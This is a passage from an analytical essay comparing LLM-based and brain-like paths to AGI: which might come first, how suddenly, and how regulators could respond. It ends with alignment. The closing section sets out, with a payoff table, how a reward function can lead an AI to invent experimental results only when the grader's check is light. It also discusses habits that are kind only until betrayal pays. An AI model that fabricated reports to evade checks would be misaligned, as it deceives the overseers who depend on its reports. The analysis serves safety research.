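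A more basic problem with applying Arthur's model is that his adopters choose between two technologies that work, but nobody can adopt brain-like AGI yet. Arthur briefly considers a variant closer to research, in which adopting a technology only raises the chance that someone will improve it. In that variant, LLMs' lead makes further discoveries about LLMs more likely but doesn't guarantee that those discoveries will produce AGI. Researchers could stay with LLMs long after another method would have served them better, which would delay brain-like AGI without bringing LLM-based AGI any closer.

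### When a temporary push is enough

Arthur's results sound discouraging for anyone who wants to change course late. A later model is more hopeful. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, consider an economy that can produce its goods with clean or dirty inputs, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. Scientists choose each year which kind of machine to improve, and they go where they expect the most profit. The ratio of expected profits is:

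Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

The letters *c* and *d* stand for clean and dirty. Π is a scientist's expected profit, η is the chance that her research succeeds, *p* is the price of the input, *L* is the number of workers producing it, *A* is the quality of the existing machines, and α is the share of production that comes from machines. If the ratio is above 1, scientists can expect more profit from working on clean machines.

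The last term favours whichever sector is already ahead, because an improvement to a good machine is worth more than the same percentage improvement to a bad one. The number of workers also favours the leader if customers can easily switch from one input to the other. The price term favours the backward sector, whose product is scarcer and therefore more expensive. When clean and dirty inputs are good substitutes, the leader's advantages outweigh the price effect. All the scientists work on dirty machines, which improves those machines and gives the next year's scientists even more reason to work on them. Without intervention, the model economy eventually destroys its environment.

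A government can break this cycle by subsidising clean research heavily enough to tip the ratio towards it. Clean machines then improve while dirty ones don't. After enough years, clean research is more profitable even without the subsidy, so the government can stop paying and the shift in research will be permanent.

This doesn't really contradict Arthur, because he is talking about small subsidies, while Acemoglu and colleagues allow a subsidy as large as necessary. Both find that waiting makes it harder to change paths. For example, suppose research improves machines by 10 per cent a year, α is one third, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between inputs when relative prices change, is 4. If dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones when the subsidy begins, the economy takes four years to reach the output it would have reached in one year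 without the subsidy. If they are four times as good, it takes eight.

In the model, a temporary subsidy prevents disaster only if the environment starts out healthy enough and the elasticity of substitution between the clean and dirty inputs is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 in this example. If the elasticity is between 1 and 1.5, scientists still switch to clean research permanently, but the growing economy keeps using more of the dirty input.

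If LLM-based and brain-like AGI are close substitutes, the model gives some reason to think that a strong push could move most researchers from one path to the other, and that they would then stay there. But moving most of them may not be enough. Pollution depends on how much dirty energy everyone uses, so a few engineers who kept working on coal would do little harm, whereas a few researchers who kept working on brain-like AGI could still find the cortex's algorithm.

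### Evidence from reactors and cars

In 1990, the economist Robin Cowan published a history of nuclear power that examined it as a case of lock-in. The United States Navy had chosen light-water reactors for its submarines, and engineers learned a great deal from building them. By the time utilities wanted reactors for power stations, light water had a long head start, and it came to dominate even though many engineers thought other designs were better. This fits Arthur's model, but it is only one case, and the engineers' view is hard to verify because the other designs never had the same chance to mature. The case does show how much influence one large early customer can have.

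Car patents offer a more systematic test. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2012) sorted patents from 80 countries over several decades into dirty ones, for internal combustion engines, and clean ones, for technologies such as electric and hybrid cars. They looked at whether firms facing higher fuel prices, including tax, invented different things.

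In the main estimates, which cover 3,412 firms and individual inventors, a 10 per cent higher fuel price was associated with about 9 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. Firms with 10 per cent more past dirty patents later filed about 5 per cent more new dirty patents, but only about 1 per cent more clean ones. The published version, *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), also simulates how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technologies to overtake dirty ones.

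In a later review, Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022) report ample evidence that innovation responds to incentives such as higher energy prices. Both worked on the car study, so their review isn't independent of it, but the basic finding is not surprising, because firms that want to save money look for ways to use less of whatever has become expensive.

Computing power is the closest thing to fuel in LLM development. If governments tax or ration it, researchers will have more reason to look for methods that need less of it, and Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need very little. A policy meant to slow AGI down could therefore push some research toward the brain-like path. No one knows how strong this effect would be. Higher fuel prices could push car makers toward electric motors because they already knew how to build them, but higher computing costs would only encourage researchers to search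 for an algorithm they might not find.

### Why steering might fail anyway

Scientists often make the same discovery at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Once the necessary ideas are in circulation, it may hardly matter whether any particular person pursues them. Friedrich Engels took this view of history in general. As Arthur notes, he thought someone else would have filled Napoleon's place if Napoleon had not existed.

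If brain-like AGI is like calculus, a researcher who decides not to work on it achieves little. If ten groups are searching independently with equal chances of success and one gives up, the total chance of success in any short period falls by a tenth. People who fear the result would still gain something by persuading one group to stop, but they would have to persuade most of the field to get a long delay.

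But some ideas go undiscovered for decades after they become possible. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes gives the examples of wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, and causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework for it. He is answering the objection that someone would already have found a much better kind of AI if it existed. He concedes that such late breakthroughs are rare when there is a lot of money to be made.

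His examples also matter for steering. If the cortex's algorithm is a simple idea that everyone has overlooked, one unusual researcher could bring its discovery forward by many years, and keeping that researcher away from the problem could delay it by just as much. But nobody knows who that researcher is. A donor can still improve the odds of an early discovery by funding many promising people, while someone who wants to delay it doesn't know whom to keep away.

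Profit is another obstacle. When clean energy takes over in Acemoglu's model, researchers stop working on dirty machines because there is more money in clean ones. But when researchers leave a path to AGI because it is dangerous, the profit is still there for others to pursue. For now, profit mostly keeps the large companies working on LLMs. If progress on LLMs stalls, those companies will have enormous budgets and urgently need a new idea, which could speed up brain-like AGI more than anything a campaigner or charity does.

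There is also no central "we" to choose between the paths. Byrnes has said this about plans to halt AGI, and Bostrom acknowledged it when he first proposed steering technology. Nielsen quotes him as saying that how much power we have over the order "depends on how we define 'we'". In Arthur's model, each adopter picks whatever is best for them at the time, and nobody pays them to explore a less developed option that might help everyone later. In his island example, a single driver can't change which side of the road everyone uses by switching sides.

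People can change the odds of which kind of AGI comes first without everyone agreeing or anyone controlling the outcome. How much they can change those odds depends on the size of the field and the habits of its researchers.

### A small open field and a very large industry

Brain-inspired AGI research is easy to speed up because the field is small, cheap and mostly public. In Byrnes's account, AGI comes from researchers who experiment with toy models and put their papers and code online. Astera's programme may already be a sizeable addition to the field. When one group publishes a useful result, every other group can use it.

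This research is hard to slow down for the same reasons. The researchers don't need an expensive machine that someone could withhold, and they don't all work for the same few employers. A researcher who keeps a result secret can't stop others from finding it themselves. The argument from simultaneous discovery is strong here if the remaining steps are fairly obvious, but weak if they depend on one strange insight.

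The LLM industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars, and lock-in and profit describe it much better. One more researcher or grant makes almost no difference to its pace. But it has far fewer decision-makers, and they depend on a long supply chain, which gives a government that wants to slow LLMs a place to start. Nielsen points to ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips. The United States pressed it to restrict sales to China in 2018, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2024. People in the chip industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks catching up could take well over a decade.

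None of this would stop a cheaper path to AGI. Nielsen also observes that small teams with limited resources can often outperform a frontier system a few years after it appears. Governments can use chips to exert some control over LLMs for a while, but perhaps very little over brain-like AGI.

### A simple race

To see what these levers could do, suppose LLM-based AGI has a constant arrival rate of 0.15 a year and brain-like AGI has a constant rate of 0.03. These rates are illustrative, not forecasts. In any short period, such as a week, LLM-based AGI would be five times as likely to arrive as brain-like AGI.

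Call the rates *l* and *b*. Whenever the first AGI arrives, the chance that it is brain-like is just that path's share of the total rate:

P(brain-like first) = *b*/(*l* + *b*) = 0.03/0.18 = 16.7%

The average wait until either kind of AGI arrives is 1/(*l* + *b*), or 5.6 years. The table shows the effect of speeding up or slowing down a path by a fifth.

| Change | Brain-like AGI first | Average wait for either |
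|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 5.6 years |
| Brain-like research a fifth faster | 19.4% | 5.4 years |
| Brain-like research a fifth slower | 13.8% | 5.7 years |
| LLMs a fifth faster | 14.3% | 4.8 years |
| LLMs a fifth slower | 20.0% | 6.7 years |
| Both a fifth slower | 16.7% | 6.9 years |

Speeding up a favoured path always leaves less time to prepare. Making LLM progress a fifth faster would raise the chance that LLM-based AGI arrives first by 2.4 percentage points, but would leave nearly ten months less to prepare. Slowing brain-like research by a fifth would raise that chance by 2.9 points and add about two months, but nobody knows how to do that.

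Slowing LLMs delays AGI by about thirteen months, more than any other single change, but it also raises the chance that brain-like AGI comes first. Brain-like AGI doesn't arrive any sooner, but it has more time to arrive before LLM-based AGI. The effect is smaller over a fixed period. The chance that brain-like AGI arrives within ten years and before LLM-based AGI rises from 13.9 to 15.5 per cent.

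Gaining time before AGI arrives and getting the better kind first are separate goals, and a policy may help with one while harming the other. For climate policy, Acemoglu and colleagues similarly recommend a carbon tax to cut pollution now and a separate research subsidy to change what scientists work on, because a tax large enough to do both would be needlessly costly.

The calculation leaves out much, including that real rates change as people learn and that the two paths affect each other. Byrnes expects LLMs to be useful in the search for their successor, much as search engines and programming tools have been, so faster LLM progress could speed up brain-like research. It could also slow that research by keeping talented people busy elsewhere. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

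The biggest assumption is that LLMs can reach AGI at all, and whether they can affects the order of arrival far more than any of the changes in the table. Byrnes thinks they can't. If their rate is set to zero to reflect this, brain-like AGI comes first however fast LLM companies work, after an average wait of 33 years at the rate used here. Cutting that rate by a fifth would add more than eight years to the wait, compared with two months in the original race. Someone who gave Byrnes even odds of being right about LLMs would put the chance of brain-like AGI coming first at 58 per cent.

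### What pauses and campaigns do to the order

In the same calculation, stopping all LLM progress for a month while other research carried on would raise the chance of brain-like AGI coming first from 16.7 to 16.9 per cent. A full year's pause would raise it to 19.1 per cent and lengthen the average wait to 6.4 years. Pauses of a few weeks would therefore have little effect on which comes first.

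Even these figures are probably too high for most real pauses. A company that stops its largest training runs can still collect data, improve its tools and plan the next model, so it may catch up quickly afterwards. The problem with a long, thorough pause is that researchers would have to find other work. If some of them turned to new kinds of AI and doubled the rate of brain-like research for the year, the chance would be 21.5 per cent.

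A promise to slow down has the same weakness if it covers only frontier LLMs. If the leading companies agreed to make progress a fifth slower indefinitely, the outcome would resemble the fifth row of the table, with more than a year of extra time and a one-in-five chance that brain-like AGI came first. That trade should be easy to accept for people who think the order hardly matters, but harder for people who fear brain-like AGI more than LLM-based AGI.

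Byrnes also wants AGI to come later, but in *Foom & Doom 1* he worries that campaigns to pause AI focus so heavily on LLMs that they help the people trying to replace LLMs. Those researchers can tell campaigners that they dislike LLMs too, and so are on the same side. According to Byrnes, almost everyone he can think of who does this work describes it in terms that sound like safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He believes most of them are sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince their colleagues and government regulators as well as themselves.

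If he is right, a campaign could both slow LLMs and speed up brain-like research. If each changed by a fifth, brain-like AGI would come first 23.1 per cent of the time. The average wait would still rise to 6.4 years, so the campaign would delay AGI but worsen the order of arrival more than its supporters realised.

Byrnes links to several examples of researchers using this language, but doesn't show that a campaign against LLMs has brought anyone money, recruits or official support. Astera's founder does say that brain-inspired AI should be safer, so at least one large funder already knows the argument, but that doesn't mean he got it from campaigners.

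A campaign against AGI in general would avoid the problem, at least in theory. Slowing both paths by a fifth leaves the odds at 16.7 per cent and gives people 6.9 years on average. Byrnes supports public education about the risks of AGI that doesn't focus on LLMs. He expects it to delay AGI only slightly, since it would have to change the minds of researchers whom regulators can barely reach. He still thinks it is worthwhile, partly because it could bring more people into safety research.

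## How suddenly and how widely would brain-like AGI arrive?

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to arrive with almost no warning, in a world much like today's, where tens of thousands of people or groups could soon build one. *Foom & Doom 1* starts from the claim that the human cortex runs a fairly simple general learning algorithm. Training such an algorithm might take about one gaming graphics card. Once a system was clearly relevant to AGI, researchers might need only zero to 30 more person-years to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes guesses that this last step would take two years at most and perhaps no time at all.

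He argues for some of these claims much more than others. He makes a real case for the simple algorithm. He gives several reasons for thinking the last stretch would be short, but the 30 person-years and the two-year limit are guesses. He says he won't defend the computing estimate in that post, and his figure of tens of thousands of builders depends on that estimate.

### Does a simple algorithm mean a sudden arrival?

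The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. He argues that the whole brain's algorithm can't be too complicated, because the instructions for building a brain fit in the genome. There also wasn't much evolution between chimpanzees and us, yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. People can also learn new jobs without a redesigned brain. Someone who has never operated a remote-controlled robot gets much better at it within a few hours. Byrnes expects an AGI to learn in the same way, so companies wouldn't have to spend years adapting it to each industry.

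This is good evidence that a compact general learner is possible, but weaker evidence that one would appear all at once. A commenter on the post pointed out that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that were each useful on their own. If there are 20, researchers might find 10, build an AGI that is very expensive or no better than an unskilled worker, and then spend years looking for the rest.

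Byrnes replied that researchers with only some of the pieces would have a system that couldn't do anything LLMs don't already do. Another commenter compared the brain to a steam engine. Inventors developed the modern steam engine from cruder ones that worked, but someone copying it part by part might have nothing that runs until the last part is in. That seems plausible for a group that reverse-engineers the brain, but a group that reinvents the algorithm is more like the original inventors and should expect to build cruder working systems first.

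The arrival Byrnes describes is sudden partly because he measures it from the point when a system impresses people who already have LLMs. That is a high bar, and he agrees that reaching it takes a lot of work. Researchers in the field might see steady progress for a decade, while governments notice only the last two years or less.

### How much computing power would it need?

A computer that could do as much computation as a brain should be able to run an AGI, given the right program. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts about how much that is. His main method counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons. He took the brain to have 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each carrying between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of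 each signal:

low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations a second

high end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations a second

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough for AGI, and put the chance that it needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the experts he talked to may have leaned towards low figures.

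Byrnes goes through the same calculation in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), but chooses the lower figures for synapses and operations per signal and gets at most 10¹⁴ operations a second. He calls even this very conservative, because copying the brain's method should take much less computation than simulating its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator to do so. He suggests that copying the method might reduce the computation by a factor of 100, though he says he isn't justifying that number. He gives a 75 per cent chance that a PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card that performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second, could run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed.

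The two estimates aren't independent, since Byrnes started with Carlsmith's numbers and lowered them. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a much higher median of 3 × 10¹⁷ at the time. But Byrnes notes that the question they answered had a lower bar for AGI, so some of them may have been picturing an enormous LLM.

All these figures are for running an AGI. To roughly estimate what training would take, suppose the system needs 20 years of experience (about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds), as a person does, and computes at the same rate throughout. The costs below use a 2025 estimate by a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* that 3 × 10²³ operations cost about $200,000.

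| Estimate | Operations a second to run it | RTX 4090s to run it | Operations to train it | Cost of one training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the plausible range | 10¹³ | 1 | 6 × 10²¹ | $4,000 |
| Byrnes's upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 1 or 2 | 6 × 10²² | $42,000 |
| Probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 12 | 6 × 10²³ | $420,000 |
| High end of the plausible range | 10¹⁷ | 1,200 | 6 × 10²⁵ | $42 million |
| Metaculus median, 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,600 | 2 × 10²⁶ | $126 million |
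| Less than 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 12 million | 6 × 10²⁹ | $420 billion |

Within the plausible range alone, the cost varies by a factor of 10,000. At Byrnes's limit, a graduate student with a grant could train an AGI, and at 10¹⁵ most universities and start-ups could. At 10¹⁷, only large companies, governments and very rich donors could, including Astera, whose billion dollars would pay for more than 20 such runs. At 10²¹, nobody could do it this decade. Byrnes's figure of "tens of thousands" of builders therefore seems reasonable for the second and third rows of the table but wrong for the rows below them.

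### Would one gaming card really be enough?

A single consumer graphics card would probably not be enough to train brain-like AGI, even on Byrnes's own numbers. He expects brain-like AGI to need a thousandth of the training computation of the LLMs of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so brain-like AGI would need about 2 × 10²². An RTX 4090 at its standard rate would take more than seven years to perform that many. Byrnes says in a footnote that one card might take "many months", which would require nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. The card can approach that speed with less precise arithmetic, but a commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that it does so only when multiplying dense grids of numbers, whereas the brain's signals are sparse.

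In the same footnote, he says he actually expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are data-centre chips. At full speed, ten would finish in a little over three weeks, close to the couple of weeks he predicts, and a small company can easily rent that many. So the literal claim about a gaming card looks doubtful, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

Memory could be a bigger obstacle. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He stood by his original conclusion, even though an RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory. Jacob Cannell, who read a draft of the post, thought training would take around 1,000 graphics cards because of memory. Byrnes disagreed, though he lowered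 his probabilities a little. A thousand cards would be too expensive for most individuals, but hundreds of companies could afford them.

Byrnes's 2023 estimate of computing power is for AGI three years after people widely know how to build it, when they have had time to make it efficient. But in his account of takeoff, superintelligence arrives within two years of the first impressive system, so we can't use the estimate to work out how much computing power the first systems would need.

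Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote a detailed reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, expects early versions to need a lot of compute. He thinks they might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and that improving them would take a while. He expects that by the time anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will have used a much bigger cluster, more than a year earlier, to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. A thousandfold penalty would raise the cost in the second row of the table from $42,000 to $42 million.

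Byrnes answered a version of this in 2023. He argued that because people run far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones, a start-up or a university group could find the algorithm and get it to human level with the machines it had. He also expects developers to speed up training early, because nobody wants to wait a year for a result when a few months of work would shorten the wait. But he lists several ways his estimate could be badly wrong, and the most likely is that researchers miss one of the brain's principles and make up for it with brute force. Greenblatt expects something very close to that at first.

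Greenblatt's argument is stronger, since first versions of most things are inefficient. But a first version that needs a lot of compute wouldn't necessarily make takeoff slow. LLM companies have already built the clusters, and one of them could probably run such an algorithm as soon as it heard about it. Fewer groups could build brain-like AGI, but they would be the richest and fastest-moving ones.

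### Thirty person-years of work

Takeoff would still be slow if researchers had years of work left to do. Thirty person-years is 15 researchers working for two years. Byrnes contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a forecast of superintelligence by way of LLMs, which he says has the same stretch taking millions of person-years. He explains the difference with a formula from Bostrom:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

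Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. People who expect LLMs to take off quickly think recalcitrance is high, but that optimisation power will outgrow it once AIs do the research. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance would be low once someone had the right algorithm, so a small team could make the remaining improvements without help from AIs.

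His main reason is that brain-like AGI wouldn't learn by imitating people. An LLM easily picks up much of human knowledge that way but then has trouble going beyond it. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it well past that level takes very little more. Developers could then add neurons, speed the system up, or run many copies that pool what they learn. If they got stuck, they could look for the brain's solution in about 100,000 neuroscience papers.

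Greenblatt's analysis of the games gives this view less support. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. A version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, improved from roughly the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best in about 25 hours of training, but Greenblatt thinks this makes progress look faster than it was. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computation.

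Whether that slows anything down depends on how much a skilled human-level system costs to train. If the cost were $42,000, training with 300 times as much computation would cost under $13 million, which many companies could pay within a week. However, Greenblatt expects smaller returns in practice, with each tenfold increase in computation adding about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. He puts the gap between skilled and strongly superhuman at 5.5 standard deviations, so closing it at that rate would take about 38,000 times as much computation and cost $1.6 billion. Developers would then need better algorithms or much more money, and getting either could take years.

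### LLMs have a simple core too

Greenblatt's best objection is that LLMs also have a simple core. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain it, yet researchers worked for many years to get from there to today's models. *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (Skarupke, 2026) describes that work from a programmer's perspective. The code of a modern open LLM still looks very similar to the 2017 transformer, with the same few components stacked together, but almost every detail has changed because developers kept making many different small improvements.

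Byrnes answered several months later in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that algorithmic progress is usually measured by how much less training computation developers need to reach the same capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. Byrnes argues that better learning algorithms account for surprisingly little of this progress. Apart from the transformer and a 2022 correction to its training settings, he thinks they have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He relies heavily on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which most of the innovations tested brought small gains, adding up to less than tenfold.

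He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs about 600 times less to train. He suggests a breakdown that would fit:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better-optimised code) × 8 (better data) = 600

The breakdown is a guess made to fit the total, so it shows only that his account is possible. He adds that a brain-like system wouldn't depend on carefully prepared data, and that researchers could test ideas on it much faster because it would need so little computing power. The second point assumes he is right about the computing power, so it can't also support that claim.

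A commenter objected that MIT FutureTech had tested only six innovations when the field had produced more than 40. One of the researchers replied that the paper covered only innovations up to mid-2023. Byrnes, who says he has never trained an LLM, accepted some of the criticism and raised his estimate from 3–5x to 10x.

Even if the new figure is right, it doesn't fully answer Greenblatt, because it measures how efficiently a model learns and he was asking how long it took to make the simple core useful. Byrnes sets aside chain-of-thought reasoning and reinforcement learning from human feedback because he can't express them as gains in efficiency. Yet both took years to arrive, and LLMs would be much less capable without them. Byrnes could reply that a brain learns to reason without anyone adding a reasoning module, so brain-like AGI would need fewer such additions. He may be right, but nobody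 will know until someone builds a brain-like system.

The LLM record may also overstate how long a new kind of AI would take to develop. LLM companies spent some of those years building data centres and training engineers, and anyone starting now would already have both.

### Could developers mix the old method with the new?

Takeoff would also be more gradual if developers combined the cortex's algorithm with what they already have. Greenblatt expects them to add an early, weak version of it to LLMs, or to train it on an enormous amount of human writing. Either would give them something useful sooner, at a lower level of ability. The new method would then speed up progress on the existing trend, and people would have longer to notice it.

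Byrnes doubts that this would work. If a module in Alice's brain made her repeat whatever she had heard Bob say in the same situation, she would learn less, because she would no longer stop to ask what he meant. Predicting what Bob would say is useful to her, but copying him isn't. If the useful part is instead another brain mechanism, such as feedback loops, he thinks LLM developers already know about it.

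Greenblatt replied that Alice is the wrong test, because what matters is whether developers could find some way to use human data, even if the brain has no way to do so. LLMs trained on miscellaneous code get better at many other things, so imitation can teach a model more than how to repeat its training data. His argument seems right, since even a partial success would make developers a lot of money. Google's experiments with memory modules in LLMs are already a modest attempt to combine brain-like methods with training on human data.

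If the cortex's algorithm accounts for most of the brain's capability, as Byrnes thinks, a system that mixes LLM and brain-like parts could stay at the level of ordinary LLMs until someone got that algorithm right, and then improve very quickly. Developers could sell the system in the meantime, but outsiders would learn little from it about what was coming.

Greenblatt gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team, with less computing power than 32 H100s, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. This is a much narrower claim than Byrnes's, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years, and possibly a decade, so his range overlaps with Byrnes's. The two disagree more about what the world would look like beforehand. Greenblatt expects AI to be doing a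 lot of the world's research by then, while Byrnes thinks the new systems may become superintelligent in the laboratory before anyone has used them for anything.

### What could regulators still control?

Governments can find large data centres fairly easily, but regulating AI by monitoring who trains on them might miss brain-like AGI. A rule that covered training runs as large as GPT-4's would catch it in the bottom three rows of the table and miss it in the top three. If Byrnes is right about how much training it needs, the run would be a thousand times too small for the rule to cover. He thinks it would be only marginally helpful for governments to know where all the big data centres are and what they are running.

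Such rules also weaken over time for LLMs. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an existing LLM's abilities may fall about 20-fold in the next year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200. At the central rate, the computation needed to match GPT-4 would fall from 2 × 10²⁵ operations to 5 × 10²² in two years, roughly the table's figure for Byrnes's upper limit. A fixed threshold could therefore soon miss models that match today's with less computation, though it would still cover the companies at the frontier.

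Regulating research instead of chips looks harder still. Many past improvements to LLMs helped more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress won't work without limits on computing power. On the brain-like path, limits on computing power might not work either, leaving only the research to control. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to restrict small experiments and published code that discussing it is a waste of time. He points out that the United States once put export controls on an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the courts struck down the controls.

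Even if training needed a big cluster, the number of users might not stay small. Byrnes expects the trained weights to leak eventually. People could then run the system, and perhaps retrain it for their own purposes, with much less computing power than the original training took.

A very sudden takeoff, however, would leave little time for tens of thousands of people to join in. If the first group reached superintelligence within weeks, its system might dominate before anyone else had finished building one, and Byrnes thinks such a lead would be hard to prevent. The large number of possible builders would then matter mostly because any of them might be first, so regulators couldn't know which one to watch. If takeoff lasted two years and the method leaked early, regulators would have to deal with many builders at once.

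A short takeoff would also leave little time for testing. With LLMs, developers can study one model for months and use what they learn on the next. Even with more time, a brain-like system would be harder to test because it would keep learning. It might be unable to break into a bank's computers when tested on Monday but have worked out how by Friday.

Byrnes thinks a group that was far ahead might stretch takeoff by months if it kept its algorithm secret and used its lead for careful testing. But secrecy would prevent independent researchers from checking its work, and publishing the algorithm would let everyone else catch up. Astera's plan to publish openly would make such a delay very difficult.

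Tracking data centres is still worthwhile, because Greenblatt may be right that the first brain-like AGIs will need large ones. If so, inspectors might detect brain-like AGI before it became cheap, provided they were looking for unfamiliar algorithms as well as bigger LLMs.

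## Would brain-like AGI be harder to align?

Brain-like AGI would probably be harder to align than today's LLMs. Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. An LLM picks up a good deal of ordinary decency from human writing. A brain-like AGI wouldn't, so its developers would have to build it in, and nobody knows how to do that. If they did, the sudden arrival of brain-like AGI that Byrnes predicts would be much less frightening.

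But the training that turns an LLM into AGI might weaken what it learned from human writing. And humans, the only known general intelligences, are often kind, so the brain's algorithm can produce kind people.

### Where the motives come from

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that when an LLM does something clever, it does that particular thing almost entirely because a person would have written something similar in the same situation. A brain-like AGI, he argues, would do it as part of a plan it wanted to carry out, and it would want to because of the rewards it had received.

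Byrnes illustrates the point about LLMs with made-up odds of a model producing a difficult proof. Before training, the odds are 1 in 10⁵⁰. Imitating human text raises them to 1 in 1,000. Reinforcement learning from people's ratings then raises them to 1 in 100, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, imitation accounts for about 95 per cent of the increase (47 of the 49.5 factors of ten). He concludes that the later training mostly selects among behaviours the model already has.

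This tells us more about abilities than about motives. In the same example, the later training multiplies the odds by 300. If one in 300 of the model's habits were deceitful, and that habit scored best, an increase that large could make it common. So an LLM could learn nearly all its skills by imitation and still end up with motives shaped by the later training.

Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI without innate social drives could understand exactly what a person wanted and not care whether they got it. In his example, a man called Ahmed stands in a queue for a few minutes and gets an ice cream. Someone with no social drives would learn from this where to get ice cream and how long it takes. She might join the queue if she already wanted one, but the mere fact that Ahmed was queuing would give her no reason to. Most people would feel sorry for Ahmed if he looked sad, or feel some pull to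 do what he is doing, or to avoid it if they look down on him. Byrnes thinks these reactions come from innate drives.

An LLM imitates the kind replies in its training text. People who are kind in that text mostly stay kind when the situation changes, and the model learns this pattern too. Byrnes therefore thinks users are broadly right to believe that Claude's niceness doesn't hide a secret plot. If a brain-like AGI seemed nice, he would be almost certain it was pretending, unless someone had first invented a new way to align it.

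Later training can undo the kindness an LLM learns from imitation. Suppose imitation leaves a model with 60 habits that are reliably kind, 3 that are kind only until betrayal is advantageous, and 37 that are rude or incoherent. Human raters can train away the 37 but can't distinguish the 60 from the 3, so reliably kind habits still outnumber conditionally kind ones by 20 to 1. Training on checkable tasks then rewards whatever succeeds, which Byrnes expects to favour the conditionally kind habits. A brain-like AGI would lack the 60 reliably kind habits from the start.

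He says this applies best to LLMs as they were before developers turned to heavy reinforcement learning. He expects that any LLM that did reach AGI would need much more reinforcement learning and the ability to keep learning, and would lose most of its advantage in the process. Deciding which path should come first requires knowing whether brain-like AGI would be harder to align than LLM-based AGI. His argument supports that claim much less strongly than it supports the claim that brain-like AGI would be harder to align than Claude.

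### A reward that favours deceiving the scorer

If a brain-like AGI's motives come from its reward function, developers need to know what a good reward function looks like. Byrnes thinks nearly all those in use are flawed because they depend only on what a system visibly does and what happens in the world. Examples include a game score and a rating of a chatbot's answer. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls such reward functions "behaviorist" and argues that they will eventually produce AIs that scheme, acting obedient while looking for a chance to do something terrible.

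Take an AI that runs experiments and writes reports, which a grader then scores. An honest report earns 1 point on average, since many experiments fail. An invented success earns 3 points if the grader believes it and loses 10 if the grader finds out. Half of the reports get a thorough check, which exposes 55 per cent of inventions. The other half get a light check, which exposes 5 per cent. The average scores are:

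| What the AI does | Thorough check | Light check | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports honestly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always invents results | −4.15 | 2.35 | −0.90 |
| Invents results only when the check is light | 1 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

An AI that can tell which check is coming gets the most reward by being honest only when the check is thorough, because the grader penalizes lies only when it catches them. Training therefore discourages getting caught rather than lying itself. The developers might still conclude that their reward function teaches honesty, since they would see that always inventing results scores worst.

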